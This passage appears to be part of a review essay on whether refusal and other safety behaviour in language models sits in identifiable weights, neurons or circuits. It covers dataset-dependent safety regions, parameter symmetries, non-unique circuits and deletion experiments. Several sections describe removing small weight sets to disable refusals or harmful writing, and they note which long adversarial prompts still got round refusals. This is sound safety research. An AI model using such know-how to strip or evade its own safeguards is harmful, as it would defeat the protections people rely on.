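The order in which Li, Su and colleagues added datasets could make the regions appear to converge. In their neuron search on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with utility neurons removed, the last sample lowered the intersection over union (IoU) by 3.3% when they started with the original dataset and then added the nine new samples. When they started with the new samples instead, adding the original dataset last lowered the IoU by 23.7%.

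Both sequences end at the same value because they contain the same ten regions. The new samples all came from one source and were nearly identical in average meaning, as measured with an OpenAI text-embedding model, while the original dataset differed slightly from them. The flat end of the first curve shows only that the ninth sample resembled the eight before it. The region from the original dataset also overlapped less with each of the other regions than they did with one another, by at least 0.10.

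To test the role of meaning directly, they built datasets that each covered one type of harm. For SNIP and Wanda, they used five types, including drugs, violence and human trafficking. Datasets with more similar meanings tended to give more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For neurons, they used twelve types, and the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. Even the highest would account for about 8% of the variation in overlap.

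The evidence for SNIP is weaker than the correlations suggest. Five datasets give only ten pairs, and in Llama-2-7B-Chat the p-values for SNIP were between 0.10 and 0.13, so the pattern could easily be due to chance. The p-values for Wanda were about 0.01. These tests appear to treat the ten pairs as independent, although each dataset is in four of them, which makes the p-values lower than they should be.

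### Why the regions might differ

Li and colleagues leave open whether a safety region exists. They suggest that there may be none, that one may exist with a fuzzy boundary, that different inputs may use different circuits, or that other neurons may compensate when a region is frozen.

Ordinary statistics would predict a fuzzy boundary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that a component's importance varies from input to input, so a score averaged over a finite dataset is only an estimate. With a hard cut-off, small errors in the scores can then lead to large differences in which components are included in the region.

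If a weight's score varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, its average over 128 prompts has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.044$. A weight with a true average of 1.02, just above a cut-off of 1.00, then passes in about 67% of datasets, and passes in all of ten datasets only 2% of the time. A weight with a true average of 1.10 passes in all ten 89% of the time. Different datasets therefore tend to agree on weights well above the cut-off and differ on those near it, even though every weight has a definite true score.

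With 12,800 prompts instead of 128, the first weight would almost always pass the cut-off too. If noise is the main problem, larger datasets should push the IoU towards 1, and the weights that appear in only some regions should have scores close to the cut-off. Noise almost certainly explains part of the disagreement, because the Llama-3-8B-Instruct regions from the nine near-identical samples still had a joint IoU below one half with utility neurons removed, and differences in topic can hardly explain that.

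If different inputs use different circuits, larger datasets would not remove the disagreement this causes. Regions found with drug prompts would converge on one set and regions found with cybercrime prompts on another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports signs of both noise and input-dependent circuits outside safety. It compared circuits found with four samples of 1,000 prompts each. A more principled way of scoring connections produced agreement at least as high as the standard method did, and often higher, which suggests that the standard method is noisy. Different prompt templates also activated distinct circuits.

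A direct test would be to delete the region found with drug prompts and then check whether the model still refuses cybercrime requests. Orgad and colleagues found that deleting weights identified from one type of harmful content also reduced the production of other types. This is evidence against completely separate circuits for producing each type, but refusal may be organised differently.

Compensation, where other components take over the role of a removed one, is a weaker explanation for the low overlap. SNIP and Wanda compute their scores on the intact model, and the LoRA search ranks trained weights by size, so none of the three removes anything. The neuron search removes neurons, but only one at a time. Compensation after a whole region is frozen or deleted is a separate problem.

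The hypothesis that there is no region is the hardest to establish, because a poor search method could also fail to find a real one. If it is true, then however large and varied the datasets are, deleting the weights identified from every dataset should weaken refusals no more than deleting other weights of similar size whose removal harms the model's ordinary abilities as much.

### Different members, same function

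Low overlap would matter less if the different regions served the same function. Li and colleagues measured which components each search selected but left the relation between overlap and safety outcomes to future work. Their results therefore do not show whether deleting each of the ten regions would weaken refusals equally.

The best evidence that membership can vary while function stays the same comes from a much simpler task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after A B C D, some other words and then A B C, the right answer is D. The researchers drew the words from four bands according to how often they appear in the training text, and added a mixed control. They searched for the circuit three times for each model in each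 condition, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits differed between frequency bands and between repeated searches within one band. But connections that appeared in only one band's circuit also improved copying in the other bands. In the four larger models, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these transformers, deletion experiments showed that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuit search found differences in both structure and function.

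An equivalent test for safety would delete only the weights that all ten regions share, then separately delete only those that appear in some regions but not all, and measure refusals on each dataset's prompts each time. If the shared weights accounted for nearly the whole effect, a real and useful safety region could exist despite an IoU of 0.29. The copying result is not enough to predict the outcome, because those models are small and their circuits consist of connections between components, not individual weights.

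Mahale reached a different conclusion about the GPT-2 name task. Circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, with an instability score of 0.27 against 0.42. But their functional agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two findings are compatible because Mahale varied the method of analysis, while Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only the input. The idea that regions with different members serve the same function is therefore more plausible when one method found them with different prompts than when different safety studies found them with different methods.

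## Why a behaviour may have no unique location in the weights

Larger identification datasets would remove some of the disagreement between safety regions, but they would not lead to a single region if several fit the evidence equally well. This can happen because different weights can compute exactly the same function, so a model's behaviour does not determine how important each weight is. It can also happen because, within one set of weights, several parts may each be enough to produce the behaviour.

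### Different weights, same function

The simplest case is renumbering the neurons within an MLP layer. Each neuron has its own row in the gate and up matrices and its own column in the down matrix, and swapping two neurons' rows and columns doesn't change what the model computes. A claim about a neuron in one model still holds after the swap, because the neuron keeps its role under a new number. But a label such as "neuron 812 in layer 9" can't be used to find a neuron with the same role in a separately trained model.

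Attention heads allow much more than renumbering. A head multiplies each token's vector by a value matrix $W_V$, adds up the results in proportions set by the queries and keys, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_O$. Any invertible matrix $M$ can go between the two, provided its inverse follows:

$$W_V W_O = (W_V M)(M^{-1} W_O).$$

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists this freedom for every head of a standard transformer, along with the freedom to reorder the heads.

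Rotating an attention head's internal coordinates can change the importance scores of its weights without changing what the head computes. For example, a tiny head might turn one input number into two internal numbers, then combine them into one output number. With value weights $v = (1, 0)$ and output weights $o = (1, 0)$, it multiplies its input by $p = v \cdot o = 1$. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns each into about $(0.71, 0.71)$, and their product is still $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. The head's output is unchanged, but it now has two equally important value weights instead of one.

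If the loss $L$ depends on the head only through $p$, the gradient for value weight $i$ is $o_i \cdot dL/dp$. The signed version of the SNIP score, weight times gradient, is $v_i o_i \cdot dL/dp$. The table gives this score in units of $dL/dp$. The last row uses $M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, which stretches some directions and shrinks others.

| Coordinates | $v$ | $o$ | $p$ | Signed scores of $v_1, v_2$ | $p$ without $v_1$ | $p$ without $v_2$ |
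|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| rotated | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| stretched | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 | 2, −1 | −1 | 2 |

The signed scores add up to 1 in every row, and the same is true of full matrices. If $G$ is the gradient for $W_V$, then the gradient for $W_V M$ is $G M^{-\top}$ (where $M^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $M$, transposed), and

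$$\sum_{i,j} (W_V M)_{ij}\,(G M^{-\top})_{ij} = \operatorname{tr}(M^{\top} W_V^{\top} G M^{-\top}) = \operatorname{tr}(W_V^{\top} G),$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. $M$ cancels out of the total but not out of the individual entries. It doesn't cancel out of SNIP's total either. SNIP ignores signs, so its scores in the three rows add up to 1, 1 and 3.

The effect of deleting a weight also depends on the coordinates. Suppose the model refuses whenever $p$ exceeds 0.4. In the original coordinates, deleting $v_1$ stops the refusal, but in the rotated coordinates, deleting either value weight leaves $p$ at 0.5, so the model still refuses.

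### What survives a change of coordinates

In Llama-3-8B, each layer has 32 heads with 128 internal numbers each, and the heads share eight sets of keys and values. Heads that share a set must also share $M$, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out for rotations. Each layer therefore has eight free 128 by 128 matrices, or 131,072 free numbers, and changing them can alter all 21 million of the layer's value and output weights.

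The query and key matrices have far less freedom. Llama models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors, and $M$ must be compatible with those rotations. This leaves 1,024 degrees of freedom per layer of Llama-3-8B, according to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026). *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that this kind of position encoding does not reduce the freedom in the value and output matrices.

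There is less freedom to redefine MLP neurons, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and mixing neurons before that step would change the output. Reordering the neurons still has no effect on the output, and neither does doubling a neuron's up weights while halving its down weights.

A claim about where a behaviour is located can describe the model's function only if it holds in all of these coordinates. Otherwise it describes only one way of writing that function down. Removing a whole layer, attention head or MLP neuron has the same effect in any of these coordinates, so a claim that refusal depends on such a unit can be true of the function. So can a claim about the product $W_V W_O$, which *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) identifies as all that can be determined about the two matrices from the attention output.

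A claim about individual value or output weights holds only in one set of coordinates, and so does a count of them, such as "under 3% of the weights". Claims about directions partly carry over to other coordinates. A rotation also rotates the directions that ActSVD finds, so removing them has the same effect as before. A stretching $M$ changes how much of the output lies along each direction and can therefore change which directions rank highest.

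Even the individual weights inside an MLP neuron have no fixed identity. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) mentions a compression method that rotates a model's internal representation without changing the model's function. Rotating the vector that passes between layers mixes the weights within each neuron's rows, but the neuron remains a unit.

Kim's main result is a proof that, when attention heads are scored by gradient size, rescaling the weights can produce any ranking of the heads without changing the model's outputs. Multiplying a head's query weights by $c$ and its key weights by $1/c$ leaves the outputs the same, but it divides one gradient by $c$ and multiplies the other by $c$. Each head's combined score can therefore be made arbitrarily large, independently of the others. In 66 tests on the layers of text classifiers, typically only one of the three top-ranked heads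 was still in the top three after rescaling. Kim also removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from the original and rescaled versions of one sentiment classifier, which had made identical predictions when intact. The two selections differed in four heads, and the pruned models had accuracies of 50.9% and 94.8%.

SNIP is immune to this problem because multiplying the gradient by the weight cancels $c$. Ranking weights within each row, as Wei and colleagues do, protects Wanda in a similar way. Rotations can still affect both methods. They can also affect the search for the largest LoRA weights, since the factors $B$ and $A$ can absorb an invertible matrix just as the value and output matrices can. Kim constructs a score for a whole LoRA update that no such matrix can change, but it doesn't score the update's individual ranks, because they are defined only relative to a choice of coordinates.

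### Whether training favours some coordinates

Anyone who has found a region can object that rotated models are hypothetical. Training produced one particular set of weights, and it did not treat all coordinates alike. Language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight separately. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that rotating the coordinates only rotates the path of ordinary gradient descent, whereas Adam generally takes a different path.

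*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that, in a matrix-fitting problem, rotating the coordinates changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, while reordering them or flipping their signs changed it by no more than rounding error. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam consistently did better when random rotations stayed within each layer than when one rotation mixed all the weights, which suggests that Adam benefits from structure in the usual coordinates.

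This only partly supports the reply, because Adam's result can depend on the coordinates without concentrating each behaviour in a few of them. In the matrix-fitting problem, the random starting weights had no preferred direction, so no set of coordinates could be best for Adam on average. Twelve test cases showed no systematic difference in how well it recovered the target. The nonlinearity supports the reply more strongly, but for whole MLP neurons rather than single weights.

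Researchers could test whether training concentrates refusal in a few weights by randomly rotating an aligned model's value and output matrices, which leaves its answers unchanged apart from rounding, and then repeating the search for the weights that control refusal. If ending refusals required changing many more weights than before, training must have concentrated refusal in a few of the original ones. If it required about as many, the small size of the published regions would be due more to the search method than to the model.

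### Many circuits in a tiny network

Fixing the coordinates does not guarantee a unique location. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. They tested for this in networks that were small enough to check exhaustively and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

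One such network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. On average, each circuit could be read as a series of logical steps in 535.8 different ways. For example, XOR can be "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A", and the activity of the same neurons may fit more than one such series.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate recipes and looking for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if altering a step and altering the matching neurons always had the same effect on the output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each recipe.

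As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so these tests could do little to distinguish between explanations. Language models handle far more varied inputs, which could leave fewer explanations that fit. Networks that learned several logical functions at once did have fewer explanations for each, although the decline levelled off after four functions. Richer data alone did not leave a single explanation, since a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

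### One mechanism or many in language models

Two sufficiently different circuits are enough to show that a behaviour has no unique circuit, even though no one can list every circuit in a language model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found such a pair for the GPT-2 name task by penalising the second search for reusing connections from the first. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and shared 96, an intersection over union of 4.1%. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one in all test cases.

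Different sets of connections can produce the same behaviour. Suppose four connections add 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to the score of the right name, which wins if the total exceeds 0.8. The first and last add up to 0.9, and so do the middle two, so either pair is enough. Chen, Jin and colleagues prove more generally that if contributions roughly add up and the right answer wins by some margin, a large model has so many possible subsets of connections that some with little overlap must give nearly the same total.

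After twenty searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. This small overlap does not rule out a common mechanism, because the model still gave the right name more than 90% of the time using only those 11 connections. When the researchers removed the first circuit of the original pair from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though this removed only 96 of the second circuit's connections. The second circuit therefore could not replace the first, and the few shared connections may be responsible for much of the behaviour.

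Chen, Jin and colleagues reduced this core to three connections, which on their own produced the right answer 86.7% of the time. In the intact model, cutting any one of the three left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. When they barred a new search from using any of the three, it found no good circuit for the whole task, but it did find good circuits when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. So whether a behaviour has an indispensable core can depend on what counts as one behaviour, and refusing drug requests and refusing fraud requests might count as one or two.

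Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret a similar pattern in the Pythia models as many circuits for one mechanism. Repeated searches within one frequency band found circuits whose average overlap (IoU) was 0.79 in the smallest model and only 0.39 in the largest. As in the copying task, the connections that most circuits shared recovered nearly all the performance when the task was to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject.

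They also took the vector at the final token of a prompt made of rare words and inserted it into a run on common words, and the model gave the rare prompt's answer. Such swaps succeeded at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, and just as often between frequency bands as within them. The swaps worked best in late layers, where the vector may already contain the answer, so they reveal less about how the model arrived at it.

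Mahale argues that different circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Half of all pairs of circuits for the GPT-2 name task shared at most 4% of their connections. Interchangeable circuits should also succeed and fail on the same examples, but the results of these circuits matched barely more often than chance.

The strength of this argument depends on the quality of the circuits. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy rose with size from 51% to 95%. Two circuits that are right about half the time may have little in common except that both are guessing. Agreement beyond chance was also close to zero among the larger, more accurate circuits, but that result depends on a small number of mistakes. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. The two studies may therefore disagree because their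 circuits differed in quality, as well as because Mahale varied the method of analysis.

### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

The circuits in these studies consist of connections between components, but many safety regions consist of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. The study follows a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, which changed a larger model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons.

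Yavuz used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character in The Lion King. Answering this one means first identifying Simba and then Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases across the three models, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 selected neurons.

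The full group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This was much more common when the model had a small preference for the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had a large one (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large after seeing some of the data. If refusals behave similarly, a refusal that the model only slightly prefers could be overturned through many different neurons, while the sets that overturn a strongly preferred refusal would tend to share neurons.

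The groups kept their effect when Yavuz rephrased the question but had little effect on other questions. A region found with one narrow set of harmful prompts could be just as specific to those prompts.

In an experiment with a smaller model, zeroing and resampling again led to opposite conclusions. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the activations barely varied between questions. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, but showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city. A comparison with random neurons, which many safety studies rely on, would not have revealed this.

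Yavuz's counts apply only within the chosen groups. Yavuz favoured neurons with strong individual effects when choosing these groups, and used at most 11 questions per model. Even where all the successful subsets within a group overlapped, neurons outside it could provide further alternatives.

### Whether a unique location matters

One response is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control a model, even if other explanations do so equally well. They point to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics are based on different underlying entities but make the same predictions. In 2025, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for a pragmatic approach in which researchers choose test tasks where success would bring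 them closer to their ultimate goal.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) replies that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. Suppose the test is whether deleting a region ends refusals, and the goal is to keep refusals intact during fine-tuning. Several regions could pass the test, but some of them might not serve the goal. On this argument, even a pragmatist needs enough identifiability to exclude the regions that would fail.

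A realist holds that a network implements one particular algorithm, so uniqueness is harder for them to give up. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a realist needs evidence that singles out this algorithm, and that preferring the simplest explanation may not be enough to do this. In the paper's example, a symmetry of the model turns one minimal explanation into another, so any criterion that is unchanged by that symmetry rates the two equally.

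Locating a mechanism also does not guarantee control over it, as the experiments on editing facts showed. This could be because the mechanism is only one of several that jointly produce the behaviour, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes as hard to rule out.

Whether it matters that a behaviour has no unique location depends on the purpose of the safety work. An auditor can show that refusals are fragile by finding one small set of weights whose removal ends them, but protecting refusals requires knowing every such set. If damage to either of two separate groups of neurons can end refusals, freezing one group leaves the other open to damage.

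In GPT-2, either of two circuits can do the task alone, but freezing one during fine-tuning might not preserve the behaviour. Chen, Jin and colleagues tested each circuit with all other connections set to zero. Fine-tuning would instead give those connections new values, which could counteract the frozen circuit.

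## Whether safety can be separated from general capability

Safety is separable from general capability to the extent that a developer can change a set of weights that supports it without affecting the model's other abilities. This could be possible even if several sets of weights can each support refusals, because the developer could work with any one of them. The two most developed studies of the question disagree. One found that the directions in which alignment training moved the weights matter for learning mathematics as well as for safety. In the other, deleting at most about one weight in 100,000 removed most of a model's ability to write harmful content, with little effect on its scores on standard tests.

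### Separability as a trade-off curve

A deletion experiment gives one point: safety behaviour changed by so much, and accuracy fell by so much. Orgad and colleagues argue that separability is a property of the whole curve through such points. Let $b$ be the amount of utility a researcher is prepared to lose. In the earlier notation, the curve is

$$C(b) = \max_{R\,:\;U(\theta)-U(\theta_{\setminus R})\,\le\, b}\ \bigl|S(\theta)-S(\theta_{\setminus R})\bigr|,$$

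the largest change in the safety score $S$ that any deletion can achieve within the budget.

Suppose 100 equally important weights support both arithmetic and harmful writing. Deleting ten of them removes a tenth of each ability, so the curve of harmful writing lost against arithmetic lost is a straight line. Now suppose harmful writing also requires five other weights that arithmetic doesn't use. Deleting those five eliminates harmful writing without reducing arithmetic, so the curve is already at its maximum where the arithmetic loss is zero.

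Since nobody can try every set of weights, a measured curve is only a lower bound on $C$. A steep curve shows separability on the tests used, but a flat one may just mean that the search missed the right weights.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines a related quantity, the alignment tax, as a pretrained model's score on general tests minus the same model's score after safety training. It measures the capability lost when safety is added, and it depends on the training method. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), Qwen3 and Llama models that learned safety and general tasks through a shared style of reasoning became safer while keeping or improving their general capability. A low alignment tax doesn't imply separability, though, because safety that shares mechanisms with general reasoning could be added with little loss of capability and still be impossible to remove without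 a large loss.

### Weights that serve both purposes

The deletions by Wei and colleagues described earlier give two points on such a curve, both with nearly all refusals gone. Deleting the top-scoring refusal weights cut accuracy from 0.58 to about 0.35, which alone would have suggested that safety and utility were inseparable. But accuracy stayed above 0.5 when they spared the weights also used for ordinary instructions, so much of the loss in accuracy came from the choice of weights.

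Their finding that safety and utility weights overlap more in attention than in the MLP also held when they compared the leading 100 output directions of each matrix. Some overlap is expected because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model has to understand a harmful request before it can refuse it.

However, safety and helpfulness can depend on the same neurons in different ways. Chen and colleagues found that the MLP neurons most important for safety and for helpfulness overlap heavily, while those for abilities such as reasoning are distinct. When they set the shared neurons to the activations that helpfulness training produces, safety got worse, and the activations from safety training made helpfulness worse. They propose that the alignment tax arises because the same neurons have to take different values for the two purposes. A neuron's activation can differ between prompts, so the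 two purposes conflict only when both values are needed for the same prompt, or for two prompts the model treats alike.

### Projecting updates onto the alignment directions

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues asked whether alignment training marks out directions that belong to safety alone. Several defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that it does. They took five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with about 1 to 7 billion weights, and subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's. For each matrix this gives an alignment update $\Delta_A$. Singular value decomposition, which ActSVD applies to a matrix's outputs, here ranks directions by how much of this update lies along them. If $P_k$ is the projection onto the top $k$ directions and $\Delta_T$ is a later update, the two versions of the fine-tuned matrix to test are

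$$W_A + P_k\Delta_T \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_A + (I-P_k)\Delta_T.$$

The first version keeps only the changes that fine-tuning made along the alignment directions, and the second keeps all the other changes. If those directions encoded safety, the first version should preserve the effects of harmful training but lose those of harmless training.

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful question–answer pairs. They measured utility as accuracy on GSM8K and harm as a judge's average score on a scale from 1 to 5. As controls, they projected the updates onto randomly chosen alignment directions and onto directions from a random matrix.

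For both harmful and useful updates, the share of the update's squared length that survived the projection rose linearly with $k$, whichever directions were kept. Keeping the top alignment directions preserved more of the gain in mathematics than keeping random directions did, but also more of the rise in harm. The table shows the published scores converted into shares of the full fine-tuning effect, with half of the directions kept.

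| Model | Mathematics gain kept: top / random | Harm increase kept: top / random |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 52% / 39–43% | 56% / 43–45% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% / 43% | 69% / 35–43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% / 27% | 49% / 22–28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% / 0–14% | 44% / 22–28% |
| Llama-2 7B | 60% / 50% | 52% / 21–25% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the directions amplify useful and harmful behaviour equally. Their figures are better evidence that the directions amplify both than that they do so equally. In Llama-2 7B, the top directions kept more than twice as much of the harmful behaviour as random ones did, but only a fifth more of the mathematical ability. Such differences are suggestive at best, because reported accuracy has only two decimal places and a change of 0.01 is 14% of the whole gain in Qwen2.5 7B.

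In the next experiment, which is closer to what a defence would face, the researchers mixed 20% harmful examples into the mathematics data, trained on the mixture, and tried to filter out the harm by removing the part of the update along the alignment directions. Utility and harm fell together. Utility fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harm fell at about the same rate, so the targeted filter was worse than an untargeted one. The apparent selectivity in Llama-2 7B also disappeared with the mixed data. At the halfway point, its harm score was 2.15 when the alignment directions were removed, against 2.09 and 2.15 for the two random sets.

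Ponkshe and colleagues then looked for a safety subspace elsewhere, by measuring how far the leading directions of different updates overlap. For two sets of perpendicular directions $Q_V$ and $Q_W$, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)},$$

where the numerator adds up the squared entries of the product and $k_V$ and $k_W$ count the directions in each set. For two single lines it is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so lines at 45 degrees score 0.5. If safety had its own subspace, alignment and harmful fine-tuning should both act in it and overlap strongly. All pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, but the strongest overlap was between the useful and harmful updates.

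The useful and harmful updates may overlap because they start from the same aligned model and use the same training recipe, whereas the alignment update starts from the base model. A second set of runs partly addresses this objection. Ponkshe and colleagues did their own safety training on the base models, using safe answers, then fine-tuned the results as before. Useful and harmful training again shared a starting point, but the largest overlap was now between the useful update and the safety update. However, this safety training worked poorly, lowering the harm score of Llama-2 7B from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 after Meta's alignment. The safety update's leading directions may therefore have had little to do with refusing. Preference tuning one small Llama model and projecting ten layers one at a time in the smallest Qwen model gave the same overall result.

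The overlap score also ignores sign. A line contains both $v$ and $-v$, so an update and its reversal overlap completely, even though one may install refusals and the other remove them. The same problem affects comparisons of the model's internal vectors, where Ponkshe and colleagues found that mathematics prompts and harmful prompts occupy largely overlapping subspaces. If harmful prompts sat at $+1$ on some line and harmless ones at $-1$, both groups would span the same line and overlap perfectly, but a threshold at zero would always separate them. High overlap is therefore compatible with the probes described earlier, which separate harmful from harmless requests very accurately.

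### Removing the ability to write harmful content

Orgad and colleagues tried to delete the weights in a finished model that help it write harmful answers once its refusals have failed. To find them, they scored weights on harmful answers from versions of each model that no longer refused. The score is signed, so it separates weights that support such answers from those that suppress them. They then kept any weight that ranked high on ordinary instructions. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 14 and 32 billion weights.

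Deleting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights had a large effect. In the Llama model that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights, compared with about 200 million for Wei and colleagues. To check that the models had lost more than their willingness to answer, Orgad and colleagues tested them with refusals disabled and the first words of a harmful answer supplied. They allowed deletion to lower accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, by at most 0.05 points. Within that limit, deletion cut the harmfulness score in these tests by 82% in the Llama model and by 95% and 91% in the two Qwen models. The weakened models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a usable answer.

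The effect also held for most other ways of getting round refusals. For harmful requests in ten languages combined with an adversarial instruction, the score fell by more than 99% in all three models. The exception was a set of very long adversarial prompts, which still worked to a large extent on the Llama model. At one prompt length, the model with deleted weights scored slightly higher (0.245) than the intact one (0.218).

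Two controls tested whether the choice of weights mattered. Deleting the matched random weights described earlier changed neither harmful output nor ordinary performance. This is a weak test of specificity because it shows only that most weights can be deleted without noticeable effect. The more demanding control spared the selected weights and deleted the next ones in the ranking. This reduced harmfulness less than deleting the selected weights did, especially in the Qwen models with refusals disabled, and it damaged instruction following more in the Llama model.

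When Orgad and colleagues compared two types of harm, they removed every example that belonged to both, so that a request for malware that steals personal data could not link malware to privacy. Changing the weights chosen for malware still reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The sets chosen for different harms had many weights in common, but they shared almost none with the set chosen for TriviaQA.

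Orgad and colleagues also applied the method to factual knowledge, because it might be able to remove any ability cleanly. If so, its success with harmful writing would be weak evidence about how models are organised. In all three models, deleting the weights most important for TriviaQA answers reduced factual accuracy and harmful writing roughly in proportion. This also counts against the simpler explanation that harmful writing is just more fragile than factual recall, since it should then have collapsed first whichever weights they deleted.

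But factual recall is a broad ability, and a narrow one, such as writing limericks, would be a closer comparison. Some of Orgad and colleagues' other results suggest that harmful writing is not the only separable ability, and they do not claim that it is. In both models they examined for this, they could remove refusal, or the ability to explain why a request is harmful, while TriviaQA accuracy stayed within about five points of its original level. Detecting harm was separable in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model but not in the Llama model, where detection, factual accuracy and coherence declined together.

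### How separation develops in training

Orgad and colleagues used Olmo 3's published checkpoints to track how well harmfulness could be separated from general capability during the training of one 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness they could make while losing at most 0.10 points of TriviaQA accuracy. For both columns, they gave the model the first words of a harmful answer.

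| Stage | Refusals intact | Refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| first pretraining stage | 47% | not tested |
| selected material | 55% | not tested |
| long documents | 78% | not tested |
| supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| preference tuning | 98% | 94% |
| reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

The second column matters because deletion can work by making a model refuse more. After supervised fine-tuning, deletion raised the share of replies with refusals or warnings from 46% to 96%, and more than half of the apparent separation disappeared when refusals were unavailable. From preference tuning onwards, most of the separation remained. Orgad and colleagues infer that training first adds a gate that separates harmful from harmless requests, and later concentrates the ability to write harmful answers in a small set of weights that other abilities depend on less.

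The budget of 0.10 points is large, at more than a fifth of these checkpoints' initial accuracy. At half that budget, with refusals disabled, the reductions were 83% after preference tuning and 73% after reinforcement learning, so the increase is not steady. One sequence of checkpoints also cannot show that preference tuning caused the increase, rather than further training of any kind.

Results from other models are consistent with the idea that safety training makes harmfulness easier to separate from general capability. When the loss of capability was limited to 0.05 points, deleting parameters reduced harmfulness by 92% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but by only 48% in its base version. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training without explicit safety training, the reduction was only 12% once refusals were disabled. Harmfulness was already highly separable in the base Qwen models,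 but they also refused many requests, which suggests that their pretraining data included examples of refusal.

The degree of separation also depends on model size. Among the Qwen2.5 Instruct models, Orgad and colleagues found no separation at 1.5 billion weights, separation with a significant loss of general capability at 7 billion, and the clearest separation at 14 and 32 billion.

### Costs that an average can hide

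The trade-off curve between safety and utility depends on what counts as utility. On the standard tests, deleting weights reduced instruction-following the most, and the outputs showed that this was because the models had become too cautious. Some of the deleted weights normally suppress refusal.

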